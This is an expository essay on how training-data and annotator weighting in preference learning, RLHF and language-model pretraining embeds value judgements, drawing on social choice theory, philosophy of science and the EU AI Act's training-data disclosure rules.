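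### The hidden voting rule

With more than two answers, the fitted scores depend on more than which answer most people prefer in each pair. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the scores rank the answers by Borda count, a rule from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is the probability that people prefer it to an alternative, averaged over the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited data, a reward model that can give any answer any score, and annotators who see every pair equally often.

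As *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes, Borda count can reject an answer that would beat every other one in a head-to-head vote. Suppose 60% of people rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats both of the others by 60% to 40%, while everyone prefers B to C:

| Answer | Against the other two | Borda count |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% against B, 60% against C | 0.6 |
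| B | 40% against A, 100% against C | 0.7 |
| C | 40% against A, 0% against B | 0.2 |

Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to these figures gives B a score about 0.3 points above A. The model therefore predicts that 58% of people would choose B over A, but only 40% do. It makes this error because a single set of scores can't match all three results, and B's unanimous win over C raises its score.

How often annotators compare each pair also affects which answer wins. If they compare A with B exactly twice as often as each of the other pairs, A and B tie, and if they compare them more often than that, A has the highest score. A developer can therefore change the winner by changing these frequencies, even if every annotator's preferences stay the same.

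Borda count also ignores how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students, but the information matters a great deal to poorer students. If 80% of users lose 1 unit of benefit from reading it and 20% gain 20 units, the average benefit is 3.2 units, but the reward model learns to give higher scores to answers that leave the information out.

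Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that uses only comparisons can always rank answers by their average benefit to people, even with unlimited data. Preference learning does rank answers correctly if the benefit to each person varies randomly around the average in the same way for every answer, which is roughly what happens when disagreement is only noise. The researchers also caution that giving more weight to extreme preferences could be dangerous.

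They propose predicting a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. They tested this on a dataset in which half of the comparisons rewarded helpfulness and the other half harmlessness, without telling the model which was which. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving, a standard reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time, compared with 13% for one of the new models, which scored each answer by the bottom 1% of its predicted range. The new model's accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons was 66%, compared with 68% for the standard model. The disagreement in this dataset came from two sets of instructions, so the experiment is weaker evidence about disagreement between groups of people.

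### How much benefit the average can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure this loss in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. They assume that each user gets a benefit between 0 and 1 from every answer and chooses between answers according to a Bradley–Terry model based on those benefits. A number β sets how reliably the choices follow the benefits. A method's distortion is the ratio, in the worst possible population, of the highest average benefit any policy could reach to the average benefit of the policy the method produces.

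When β = 5, a user who gets a benefit of 1 from one answer and 0 from another picks the better one 99% of the time, but a user whose benefits differ by only 0.1 does so 62% of the time. Suppose about 20% of users get 1 from answer A and nothing from the others, while the other 80% get nothing from A and 0.1 from each of the others. A then wins half of its comparisons, like every other answer, although its average benefit is about 2.5 times as high as theirs. If each user makes only one comparison, the data can't distinguish A from the other answers. Gölz and colleagues use examples like this to derive a lower limit for every method, which is about 2.53 at β = 5 and grows roughly in proportion to β.

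Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) achieves that limit. It drops the scores and searches for a policy that no other policy would beat on average in direct comparisons. RLHF can do worse, and its distortion can grow exponentially with β when the policy is only allowed to move a limited distance from the original model. This happens when annotators see some answers far more often than the original model produces them. The reward model then fits the common comparisons more closely than the rare ones, and the policy has to choose between the answers whose scores are least accurate.

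These are worst cases, so they give little information about the loss in a typical population. The analysis also assumes every user makes the same number of comparisons, which leaves out the problem of prolific annotators. And a method that does well on average can still neglect a minority. With the 90:10 split, NLHF always gives answer A, as RLHF does.

### Proportional and worst-group rules

Kim and colleagues want each answer's probability to roughly match the share of people who like it best. Their method finds each answer's lowest win rate against any alternative and makes the answer's probability proportional to that rate. In the three-answer example, the lowest win rates are 60% for A, 40% for B and 0% for C, so the policy gives A 60% of the time and B 40%, which matches people's first choices exactly.

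The match isn't always so good, because populations with different first choices can produce the same comparisons. Kim and colleagues show that with *M* possible answers, no method can guarantee every group more than 2/*M* of its proportional share in every population, which is a tenth when there are 20 answers. In their experiment with 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, every film had at least 49% of its proportional share on average under their method, while under RLHF and NLHF some films that people ranked first were never recommended. However, their method's recommendations were less popular. People preferred the recommended film to a random one 60% of the time, compared with 78% under RLHF.

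Worst-group methods apply the min–max objective of group DRO to annotators. MaxMin-RLHF (Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) and group-robust preference optimization (Ramesh and colleagues, 2024) are two examples that Kim and colleagues cite. If a group's satisfaction is its chance of getting its preferred answer, the rules compare as follows for the 90:10 split:

| Rule | Chance of answer A | Users who get their preferred answer |
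|---|---|---|
| Maximize the reward | 100% | 90% |
| Proportional | 90% | 82% |
| Maximize the worst group's satisfaction | 50% | 50% |
| Give each known group its own answer | Depends on the user | 100% |

The proportional rule makes more people unhappy than always giving A, because it gives B at random, and nine out of ten people who get B wanted A. The rule makes more sense when one person asks many questions and values some variety, or when always giving one side's answer to a contested question would do harm.

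*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) pursues the last option for groups that developers know in advance and that can overlap. An assistant with user accounts can already give different answers to different people. The paper's method learns one policy that takes group membership into account. It extends the distortion limit for NLHF to every group at once, measured against the best single policy for each group. The paper contrasts this with minimizing the largest group loss, which gives a weaker guarantee.

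Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, simulating one comparison per person for training. With it, the worst-served group would have gained an average of 8% more benefit from its own best policy (a distortion of 1.08), compared with 28% more under NLHF (1.28). Small groups still need large samples, because the limit on a group's error depends on the expected number of its members in the sample. A group with a 1% share needs a sample ten times as large as a group with a 10% share.

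### Does the mix of annotators change the model?

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested how the choice of raters affects a model. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to gender-related prompts, and fine-tuned seven language models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. Training on ratings from liberal rather than conservative participants improved the models' emotional awareness scores by 5.0 percentage points, and using White rather than Black participants' ratings improved them by 4.7 points. Training on women's rather than men's ratings improved the toxicity results by 3.4 points.

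Those differences come from replacing one group entirely with another. If the effect were proportional, moving a tenth of the data from conservative to liberal raters would change the score by about half a point. Members of the same group also disagreed a lot, so a group's average describes few of its members well. How the researchers handled disagreement mattered more than who the raters were. Keeping all the individual ratings reduced toxicity 53% more than replacing them with the majority's verdict.

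In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) found that reward models were poorly aligned with the opinions of several demographic groups, though the cause could be the underlying language model as well as the annotators. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), however, 550 raters chose between actions in everyday situations, and every demographic group favoured the actions that showed a given trait about equally often. The groups could still have made opposite choices in particular situations. But if groups agree on most questions, reweighting them will change little except where they disagree.

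### Reasons to keep the plain average

Disagreement is often just error. Suppose everyone prefers A, but a fifth of the annotators aren't paying attention and choose at random. A then wins 90% of the comparisons, as it would if a tenth of the population preferred B. Always giving A is right for everyone here, while the proportional rule would give a worse answer one time in ten. Developers can't distinguish inattention from real disagreement if they have only one judgement per pair and no record of who made it.

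*Users as Annotators* (2025) estimates how careful each user is from their past choices between a stronger and a weaker model. Careful users should prefer the stronger one more often, while casual users may pick either. This could justify giving some people's judgements more weight, but a careful user with unusual tastes might look careless. Padmakumar and colleagues instead have a language model compare two answers ten times, and change the loss so that the reward model separates the answers more widely when the language model keeps picking the same one. On prompts with several acceptable answers, the correlation between the reward model's predictions and estimates of people's preferences rose from 0.57 to 0.63. The test had only 150 examples, and the language model's ten votes may not resemble those of ten people.

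New weights also create new ways to cheat. If every annotator counts equally, one person can gain influence by opening several accounts, and if small groups get extra weight, people have a reason to falsely claim membership. The plain average can also be manipulated. In the three-answer example, the 60% who like A best can make it win by falsely ranking C above B, which lowers B's Borda count from 0.7 to 0.4. When Kim and colleagues simulated one group misreporting its film preferences, the probability of that group's favourite rose by an average of 6.1 percentage points under RLHF and 1.2 under NLHF, but by less than 0.1 in one version of their own method. Manipulation is therefore a stronger argument against weights based on claimed identities than against changing the voting rule.

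Weighting people or groups also requires knowing who they are. *BA-DPO* (2026), which corrects for individual annotators' biases, recommends treating the annotators' identifiers and the estimated biases as personal data. It also leaves developers to declare which preferences count as bias, because the comparisons show only how annotators' biases differ. If every annotator favours long answers, the data look the same whether long answers are better or everyone shares a bias towards them.

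Whether the plain average is good enough also depends on why developers asked people for their judgements. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for annotators. They may extend the developers' own judgement to more cases, supply evidence about facts or community standards, or have some authority to decide as representatives of the public. Group weights are probably unnecessary in the first role, where disagreement is noise, but may be justified in the other two. Developers who wanted to extend their own judgement could settle the ten-person example by checking which annotators agree with them. If the ten represented the public, the vote would be six to four for B, however many pairs each person had labeled.

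## Is weighting by frequency a neutral default or a value judgement?

Most people who train a model never choose group weights, so each group counts in proportion to its share of the data. On one view, this measures how well the model works, and only people who change the weights bring in their values. On the opposing view, weighting by frequency already treats some errors as more important than others, even if nobody intended it. Which view is right depends on what the model can learn and what it outputs.

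### The case for neutrality

If every kind of case is as common in training as in use, the average loss estimates the average error that users will encounter. Developers can check that estimate by testing the model on new cases. If they give group B ten times its share, the average loss no longer estimates the average error users as a whole will encounter.

With enough examples and a simple enough set of candidate models, ERM will also very probably pick a model nearly as good as the best candidate. Sterkenburg (2025), in *Values in Machine Learning*, calls this guarantee an epistemic justification, because it concerns getting predictions right rather than which outcomes would be good.

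Accurate probabilities also let developers leave it to someone else to judge how bad each kind of error is. If a model gives a patient a 2% chance of pneumonia, the doctor can decide how bad a missed case would be, and another doctor using the same model can decide differently.

Finally, the data have only one set of frequencies, but infinitely many other weightings are possible. Someone who multiplies B's losses by 8 has to explain why the number isn't 4 or 20. A fixed default also makes it harder for developers to quietly favour the groups they care about. That is a good reason to start from frequencies, but it appeals to fairness and trust, so it doesn't show that the default is free of values.

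### The case against

When a model can't do well on every group, minimizing the average loss determines how much the loss on one group can rise in exchange for a lower loss on another. In the earlier two-model example, ERM selected the model with a much larger loss on each B example and a slightly smaller loss on each A example, because A was far more common. Developers end up with the model they would have chosen if they had thought that tradeoff worthwhile.

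The guarantee for empirical risk minimization (ERM) doesn't settle whether weighting by frequency is a neutral default or a value judgement, because a similar guarantee holds for a weighted average as long as the weights aren't too extreme. Developers can use the theory to minimize the average they want, but they have to choose that average on other grounds.

The loss is also a choice. The error rate counts a misread digit on a birthday card the same as one on a prescription. Weary Travelers points out that someone might care about the average false positive but the worst false negative, and no plain average expresses that. Convenience also influences the choice. Sterkenburg describes a digit-reading network from 1989 whose developers wanted few misreadings but trained it on squared error, because gradient descent needs a loss that changes smoothly. He calls such choices "epistemically unforced",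 meaning the evidence doesn't single out one option as best.

It is also hard to make the training data match the data a model will meet in use. The digits for that network came from envelopes passing through the post office in Buffalo, New York, so someone had to judge that Buffalo's mail was representative enough. The network's developers reported errors on writing styles missing from the training set.

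Even when training data perfectly match real use, the match depends on what is counted. An average over requests and an average over people can both accurately describe how people use a chatbot, but averaging over requests gives heavy users more weight, just as counting comparisons gives more weight to annotators who make more of them.

### Rudner's drug and Jeffrey's vaccine

Philosophers of science had a similar argument in the 1950s about whether scientists can do their work without judging what matters. Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that they can't. Evidence never proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People should demand more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt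 buckles has no defects.

Rudner noted that statisticians usually decide by convention how strong evidence must be. They accept a result if chance alone would produce it less than 5%, 1% or 0.3% of the time, though according to a textbook he quotes, these levels have no rigid theoretical justification. Training on examples in whatever proportions they occur in the data is a similar convention, because it sets weights that somebody would otherwise have to choose.

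Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists don't have to accept hypotheses at all. His example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. Suppose tests put the chance that the batch is safe at 99.5%, or odds of 199 to 1. If a bad dose would do a child 1,000 times as much harm as a good dose does good, a doctor should reject the batch. If the ratio for a pet monkey is only 50, a vet should use it. A scientist can serve both by reporting the 99.5%, whereas calling the batch "safe" or "unsafe" would mislead one of them.

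Rudner had anticipated this reply. He objected that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is correct, and so must still decide that the evidence is good enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists needn't accept that hypothesis either, but he considered the objection one of the most serious difficulties for his own view. Another was that physics textbooks state their laws without attaching probabilities. Sterkenburg points out that Jeffrey was therefore more tentative about the probability proposal than his reputation suggests. Jeffrey was more confident that no single verdict on a hypothesis can suit every decision people base on it.

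Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, applied the argument to an earlier stage of research. Before they have a result to report, scientists choose methods, decide which observations to trust and interpret them, and they can be wrong each time. For example, scientists studying whether the pollutant dioxin causes cancer in laboratory animals have to choose how large a difference between exposed and unexposed animals counts as real. A stricter standard produces fewer false alarms but misses more real dangers. Only a better experiment, such as one with more animals, can reduce both kinds of error. Officials who read the final result usually can't revisit these choices, because they never see them.

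Douglas also argues that values should have no direct role in deciding what is true, because hoping that dioxin is harmless isn't evidence that it is. Values should affect only how much risk of each kind of error to accept. The same limit makes sense in machine learning, where concern for a group is a good reason to want fewer errors on it but not a reason to record its cases inaccurately.

### Which models can leave the costs to users?

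Jeffrey's answer works well for a classifier with enough capacity and data to give accurate probabilities for every kind of patient. After unweighted training, each hospital can then apply its own judgement of how bad each kind of error is.

For such a model, the case for treating frequency weighting as neutral is strongest for the frequencies of the *answers* to a given input. Reweighting these makes the model's probabilities wrong, as in the earlier scan example, unless someone converts them back.

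The frequencies of the *inputs* are different, because they don't affect an unlimited learner's predictions. For such a learner, weighting inputs by frequency does no harm, but it is no more correct than the alternatives.

A limited learner is different, because the weights on inputs affect where its probabilities are informative. Suppose 20% of group B has a disease. A model that has spent its capacity on group A might give everyone in B a 20% chance. Another might pick up a sign that divides B into two equal halves, with chances of 38% and 2%. Both are calibrated, since the average is 20% either way. If a missed case is 9 times as bad as a false alarm, the best policy is to treat everyone whose chance is above 10%. These are the results for 100 members of B:

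| Model's predictions for B | People treated | False alarms | Missed cases | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% for everyone | 100 | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| 38% for half, 2% for the other half | 50 | 31 | 1 | 40 |

With the first model, the lowest cost a doctor can reach is 80, whatever cutoff they choose, because the model never learned to tell the patients apart. Treating nobody would cost 180. Leaving the costs to the doctor doesn't help in this situation, because training has already involved a choice of the kind Douglas describes, and the doctor can't see it.

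Many systems also don't report probabilities. Karaca (2021), in *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling*, considers a bank's model that outputs only "accept" or "reject" for each credit application. A bank that wants to grow will think it worse to reject a reliable customer, while a cautious bank will think it worse to lend to someone who doesn't repay. Weighting the two errors differently in training produces different models, so Karaca concludes that developers have to make value judgements on the bank's behalf. He contrasts this with models of subatomic particles or genes, which scientists build mainly to explain things that exist regardless of how people use the model.

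Karaca's argument applies most clearly to a model that outputs only a decision. If the bank's model reported the chance of repayment, the bank could set its own cutoff and would make much of the judgement about costs that the developers would otherwise make. Karaca also agrees with Jeffrey that comparing predictions with the recorded answers in a test set requires no social value judgement. Choosing the test set and deciding what result is good enough do require one.

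Karaca holds that training with equal error costs simply aims at the highest accuracy. Sterkenburg replies that the evidence doesn't require even this choice. Sterkenburg seems right in the case of a bank. Equal costs maximize the number of correct decisions, but the bank has no particular reason to want that if one kind of mistake costs it far more than the other.

Chatbots are further from Jeffrey's scientist. A pretrained language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, although limited capacity still affects where those probabilities are good. Reinforcement learning then optimizes the model for a purpose, as in Karaca's account. A person who asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe to take together usually gets a sentence rather than a probability, and the training has affected how likely the answer is to be yes.

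The difficulty may remain even when people are told about the uncertainty. Steele (2012), in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, argues that scientific advisers have to make value judgements for practical reasons, partly because of the form in which they must communicate their results. The same problem arises when an app turns a model's probabilities into "low", "medium" and "high" risk, because someone has to decide where "high" begins.

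Jeffrey's argument can therefore count against weighting by frequency as a default. A company that releases one small model for everyone is like the scientist who gives the doctor and the vet a single verdict. No single weighting will suit both. Jeffrey acknowledged that the scientist could instead make a separate decision for each use, and developers can do something similar by training separate models, if they know the uses and can afford it.

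### Would ignoring frequency be more neutral?

Group DRO ignores how common the groups are, so it may look more neutral than an average. Jeffrey discussed an older rule of the same form, the statistician Abraham Wald's minimax rule, which is to choose the option whose highest risk is lowest. Wald had shown that, under weak conditions, a minimax choice is also the best choice for someone who assumes the least favourable probabilities. Group DRO similarly minimises the loss under the worst mixture of groups.

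Jeffrey called the rule extremely pessimistic, because two people who fear different outcomes would each have to act as if the world were arranged to hurt them in particular. He granted that maximum caution is sometimes wise, but said nobody had explained when. He also rejected always using the strictest standard of evidence, because it would be wrong for every less serious use.

His objection also applies when the groups stand for uncertain future conditions, such as when developers don't know which mixture of cases a model will meet. It is much weaker when the groups are people who will all use the model. In Jeffrey's example the vaccine is either safe or not, so an unlikely danger will probably never happen. But if B is 5% of the users, its members will certainly bear whatever loss the model has on them. Someone can give them extra weight because they think a small group shouldn't bear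 a large loss for a small benefit to everyone else, without being pessimistic about the world. That is openly a value judgement, and it needs to be defended as much as weighting by frequency does.

### Consequences and judgements

Much of the disagreement comes from using "value-laden" for different things. Sterkenburg borrows distinctions from the philosopher Zina Ward (2021), who describes four ways values can relate to a choice. The choice can affect things people value, values can help cause it, they can be someone's reason for making it, or they can be a reason that would justify it. Ward illustrates the last two with a politician who votes for more health benefits for the elderly because he owns a nursing home, but could justify the vote by pointing to unequal access to care.

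Almost every model that people use is value-laden in the sense that it affects things they value, but the frequency weights used to train it need not express anyone's judgement. If Icelandic makes up 0.1% of the training data because a web crawler found that much and nobody measured it, the low share may harm Icelandic speakers, but nobody has decided that they matter less. If developers measure the share, see the model's errors in Icelandic and keep the share because more text would be expensive, they have judged that better Icelandic isn't worth the money, even though the model could be exactly the same as in the first case.

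Johnson (2024), in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, rejects the idea that values enter only through the data and the decisions people make with the results. One of her examples, which Sterkenburg recounts, is a sleeping drug that regulators approved although its trials had ignored differences in metabolism between men and women, so women took doses that were too high. Johnson argues that treating the male body as standard seemed a harmless simplification but carried existing social values with it. The example shows that a convenient default can harm the people it overlooks. Whether the default also expresses a judgement about them depends on why people adopted and kept it.

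Dotan (2021) makes a broader philosophical argument from "no-free-lunch" theorems, which imply that no learning method is accurate on every possible problem. Choosing a model therefore requires assumptions beyond accuracy, and Dotan proposes that values help to supply these assumptions. Sterkenburg objects that developers can often rely on beliefs about the task instead, for example that a digit remains the same digit when it moves slightly to the left. This is a good reply about how models generalize, but it doesn't extend to weights. Knowledge about handwriting can help a model read a particular group's digits, but it doesn't determine how much that group's errors should count.

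Rudner's claim did not require anyone to have made a conscious judgement. He said that only psychology and sociology could establish what scientists actually think as they work. He argued that a full justification of their conclusions would have to include a judgement about how serious an error would be, and that people who make this judgement "unconsciously, haphazardly" leave part of their method out of control. By that standard, if nobody chose the proportions of the training data, the case for using the model is incomplete until someone explains why its errors are acceptable.

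Not knowing the right weights doesn't make equal weights a safe choice. In Maloof's rooftop study, a guess that a missed rooftop was five times as bad as a false alarm might have been wrong, but he and his colleagues already knew it was wrong to treat the two mistakes as equally bad.

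## Who makes the weighting decisions, and who can see them?

A team that sets a language model's training mixture works with text that other people have already selected. Website owners decide what to publish and whether crawlers, the programs that download web pages, may collect it. Crawler operators decide which pages to fetch, and filter developers decide which to keep. Each decision can change a group's share of the training data, even if the people making it never measure the effect.

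### From an Icelandic website to a model

Suppose Icelandic makes up 0.1% of the text on the public web. These invented rates show how its share could change before pretraining:

| Step | Who decides | Icelandic text kept | Other text kept | Icelandic's share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to crawl | Website owners | 80% | 95% | 0.084% |
| Crawling | The crawler's operators | 50% | 70% | 0.060% |
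| Filtering | Filter authors, and the people or models that label quality | 30% | 40% | 0.045% |
| Mixing | The developer's mixture team | All, sampled three times as often | All | 0.135% |

The mixture team triples Icelandic's weight, but the language's final share is only about a third higher than its share of the web. Most of the increase makes up for earlier losses, which left only 12% of the original Icelandic text, compared with 27% of the rest. Sampling the remaining text more often doesn't bring back the missing pages. The team may still believe it has strongly favoured Icelandic.

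The post-training team then works with separate data. If none of its example answers or comparisons are in Icelandic, the language has no direct weight at that stage, whatever its share of the pretraining data. Even a small amount of post-training data can have a large effect, as it did in the experiment with ships and trade routes.

### Publishers who withhold their pages

Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to list the crawlers they don't want, but crawlers can ignore it. In *Consent in Crisis* (2024), Longpre and colleagues found that, in less than a year, new robots.txt rules had restricted about 5% of the tokens in C4 and other major collections. Nearly 45% of the tokens came from sites whose terms of service contained some restriction. The researchers expected the remaining data to be older and to contain less news and fewer forum posts.

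If developers dropped that 5%, each remaining token's share would rise by only about 5%. But restrictions can affect some groups much more than others. If Icelandic publishers withdrew half of all Icelandic text while everyone else withdrew 5%, Icelandic's share would fall from 0.1% to about 0.053%. In a small language, a few newspapers and a broadcaster may produce much of the edited text, so one company's decision could have a large effect.

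*How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) examines the websites behind CommonPool, a collection of captioned images drawn from the Common Crawl archive. Site owners used robots.txt mainly against AI crawlers, and 353,000 of the files named Common Crawl's crawler. Common Crawl obeys robots.txt, so the researchers suspect that many owners blocked the crawler after it had archived their pages. The 353,000 figure isn't an exact count of refusals, because a file can name a crawler to allow it, or block all crawlers without naming any.

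When a site owner refuses crawling after a page has already been copied, whoever uses the old copy decides whether to honor the refusal. The Apertus team removed such pages from older crawls, but another developer could keep them. Owners also lack a good way to permit one use and forbid another. *Consent in Crisis* calls for protocols that would let them allow, for example, only search engines or only non-commercial AI. Without such a protocol, a publisher who wants models to learn Icelandic but objects to commercial use may end up refusing both.

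### How the crawler chooses

Common Crawl can't download the whole web, so it uses a measure called harmonic centrality to help decide which websites to crawl and how deeply. Every other site that can reach a given site by following links adds to its score 1 divided by the fewest links needed to get there. A site that three others link to directly, and that four more reach in two links, scores 3 × 1 + 4 × ½ = 5.

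A site in a small language probably gets most of its links from the few other sites in that language, so it is likely to score low even if it is important to its readers.

*Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (Ostendorff, 2026) tested whether choosing sites by centrality finds the pages that language-model developers want. Ostendorff, who works for the foundation that runs Common Crawl, scored pages from about 533,000 websites with ten classifiers, six for quality and four for subjects such as science. He then simulated crawls that could fetch only a tenth of the pages. Compared with choosing sites at random, choosing them by centrality found 0.7 to 1.8 times as many high-scoring pages, depending on the classifier. Choosing them with advance knowledge of every site's quality would have found 4 to 8 times as many.

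Choosing by centrality also roughly halved the number of top-level domains, such as .com or Iceland's .is, in the simulated crawl. This suggests that the rule concentrates the crawl on fewer parts of the web. It doesn't measure how much text in small languages a real crawl misses, because a domain ending is only a rough guide to language.

The real crawl doesn't follow quality scores either. Across about 5.7 million sites, Ostendorff found almost no correlation (−0.08) between the fraction of a site's known pages that Common Crawl had fetched and the fraction of those fetched pages that passed a quality filter. Assuming that a site's missing pages are as good as its fetched ones, he estimates that each crawl he examined left out tens of millions of high-quality pages whose addresses were already known.

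His alternative is to fetch three pages from each site, score them, and crawl the best-scoring sites fully. In the simulations, this method found up to 7.8 times as many high-scoring pages per download as crawling every site to the same depth, though the advantage fell to 1.7 times with a larger budget.

This would save a lot of downloading, but it would also move the quality judgement from the developer to the crawler. Someone else can return to the archive with a better filter if a developer's filter scores Icelandic pages too low, but if the crawler applies that same filter, the pages never enter the archive and are lost to everyone who relies on it.

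Ostendorff's results also show how much the choice of classifier matters. One widely used quality classifier, from the DCLM project, gave the median English site a score of 0.0005 and the median non-English site 0.29. The Nemotron-CC project's quality classifier gave them 0.49 and 0.37. Their developers had trained both classifiers to recognize good English text. With a single cutoff for all languages, the DCLM classifier would strongly favour other languages over English and the Nemotron-CC classifier would favour English, although neither team had set out to rank languages. Scoring each language separately avoids this problem.

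### When doctors set the weights

The people who determine a group's share may not know that anyone will train a model. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (Konti, Tschand and colleagues, 2026) studies models that predict medical outcomes for patients who have had different tests. Patients who had the same combination of tests form a group, and the same test on different equipment counts as a different test. Under ERM, each group's weight reflects how often doctors ordered that combination while the hospital was collecting data.

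Suppose 900 of 1,000 patients had a scan and a blood test, and 100 had only the scan. The scan-only group gets 10% of the weight in the average loss. If the blood test becomes routine, that group might get 2% in the next dataset. If the hospital buys a new scanner, the first patients scanned on it form a new group with a tiny share. Doctors who order the blood test more often are deciding how to treat their patients, and the hospital is replacing a machine, but both also change the training objective.

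Group DRO removes the effect of these shares, but it can give most of the weight to patients whose tests reveal little about the outcome. The researchers prove that, for two groups from the same population, having additional tests can't raise the lowest loss a model can reach, as long as the model can ignore them. They therefore compare the groups by excess loss, which is how far a model's loss is above the lowest loss possible for that group. To estimate the lowest loss for each group, they train separate models on some of its patients and test them on others in the group. On three medical datasets, their full method lowered the worst group's loss by up to 79% compared with existing methods.

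Excess loss, however, only measures how much a better model could reduce the loss using the tests already ordered. Suppose the scan-only patients have a loss of 0.50, and the best possible model for them would have 0.48. Patients with both tests have a loss of 0.30, and their best possible is 0.20. The excess losses are 0.02 and 0.10, so training concentrates on the patients with both tests. That is a sensible use of training, but it leaves the scan-only patients with larger errors, which the hospital could reduce by ordering the blood test. If the hospital orders fewer tests for poorer patients, their high loss will count as unavoidable in training, even though the hospital could avoid part of it.

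### Who is responsible?

The case for holding the developer responsible is that it sees the combined result of all the earlier steps and can still change it. It can count the Icelandic text, measure the errors, increase the language's weight or pay for more text. It also decides whether to release the model and usually profits from it. The scarcity of Icelandic on the web explains the language's low share of the training data, but not the developer's decision to accept that share.

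But the developer can't sample pages that nobody crawled, and repeating the pages it does have brings diminishing returns. In the example above, the mixture team would have had 40% more Icelandic text if the crawler had fetched Icelandic pages at the same rate as others. A small developer that starts from someone else's filtered dataset may not have the raw pages.

Philosophers call this the problem of many hands, because many people contribute to a result that none of them intended. A newspaper wants payment for its articles, a crawler has to fetch pages in some order, and a filter's author wants to remove spam. In the example, no step before mixing lowers Icelandic's share by more than about 29%, but the steps together lower it by 55%.

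This explains how such a result comes about but does little to excuse it. People can be responsible for results they didn't intend if they could have foreseen them and checked for them with reasonable effort. Counting languages before and after a filter takes little work, and Ostendorff's study shows that a crawler's operators can examine their own selection rule too. It seems fair to expect the most from those who can correct a problem that nobody later in the process can fix. The crawler's operators are in that position for pages missing from the archive, and the developer is for the final shares. It would be much harder to defend expecting a newspaper to give away its work to raise its language's share.

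Another option is to give part of the decision to the people who will bear the errors. Icelandic speakers know better than the team choosing the data mixture how much a bad translation matters to them. A few projects have tried versions of this. In Mozilla's Common Voice, volunteers record and check sentences in their own languages, and Catalan speakers have contributed more hours than speakers of many far larger languages. In Aya, a project run by Cohere's research lab, volunteers around the world wrote instructions and answers in dozens of languages. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained a model on the resulting principles.

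In these projects the public supplied data or principles, but developers decided how much weight to give them in the finished model. Volunteers are also self-selected, so the most active ones may not represent the rest. Website owners can influence the shares more directly by blocking crawlers, but they can only reduce a group's share this way. People who don't own the websites can't make that choice, so an Icelandic reader, for example, has no say when a publisher withdraws an archive.

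### What the European Union requires

Outsiders can examine the early steps fairly well. Anyone can read a site's robots.txt file, and Common Crawl publishes how many of each site's known pages it has fetched. Once the text reaches a developer, the law and the developer's choices mostly determine what the public can see.

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies that release new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, covering every stage from pretraining to fine-tuning. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what it must contain:

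| Part of the training data | What the company must publish |
|---|---|
| All text | A size range: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or over 10 trillion |
| Languages | A description in words |
| Large public datasets | Names and, where available, links |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether there is any, and whether it is text, images, audio or video |
| Websites the company scraped itself | A description, and the names of the largest 10% of domains by amount of content |
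| Users' data | Whether the company used any, and from which of its services |
| Examples written or labeled by people | A description in words |

None of this reveals a group's share of the training data. The upper limit of the middle size range is 10,000 times the lower limit. A company can truthfully list Icelandic among its languages whether it makes up 1% of the text or 0.001%. The list of domains could show which large Icelandic sites a company scraped, but not how much text it kept from each. If the company took its web pages from Common Crawl instead, it only has to name that dataset. The notice states that companies needn't disclose the "exact mix and composition" of their sources.

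Even exact dataset sizes wouldn't show the weighting, because they are measured before training and don't include how often the developer samples each source. The template counts a public dataset as large if it exceeds 3% of the public data of its kind. Suppose a developer trains only on public text and samples one dataset, which makes up 2% of that text, four times as often as the rest. The dataset's share of training is then about 7.5%, but the developer doesn't have to name it.

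The template also has a section on filters for illegal content, but that section excludes "data selection practices" that serve other purposes, such as making a model more capable. Most quality filters that change groups' shares of the training data fall under that exclusion.

The Commission says it limits the details to protect trade secrets. But it also says the summary may help companies that build on a model assess the diversity of its data and protect linguistic diversity. A description of the languages is of limited use for that without the amount of data in each.

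Compliance started slowly. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) had found only five summaries by 12 January 2026. None came from a major provider, although several had released updated models. The January count may understate later compliance, because the EU's AI Office could not enforce the rule until 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

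Article 10 of the AI Act deals more directly with groups. It applies to high-risk systems, such as those that assess job applicants or people's creditworthiness. Developers must use data that are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose, including for the people it will affect. They must also check the data for possible biases and gaps, but they don't have to publish the results. A 2026 amendment to the Act, known as the Omnibus, postponed the start of these duties.

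"Sufficiently representative" is also ambiguous. It could mean that each group's share of the data matches its share of the population, or that there are enough examples for the model to work well on each group. Rolf and colleagues showed with their formula that the second aim can require a larger share for a small group than the first.

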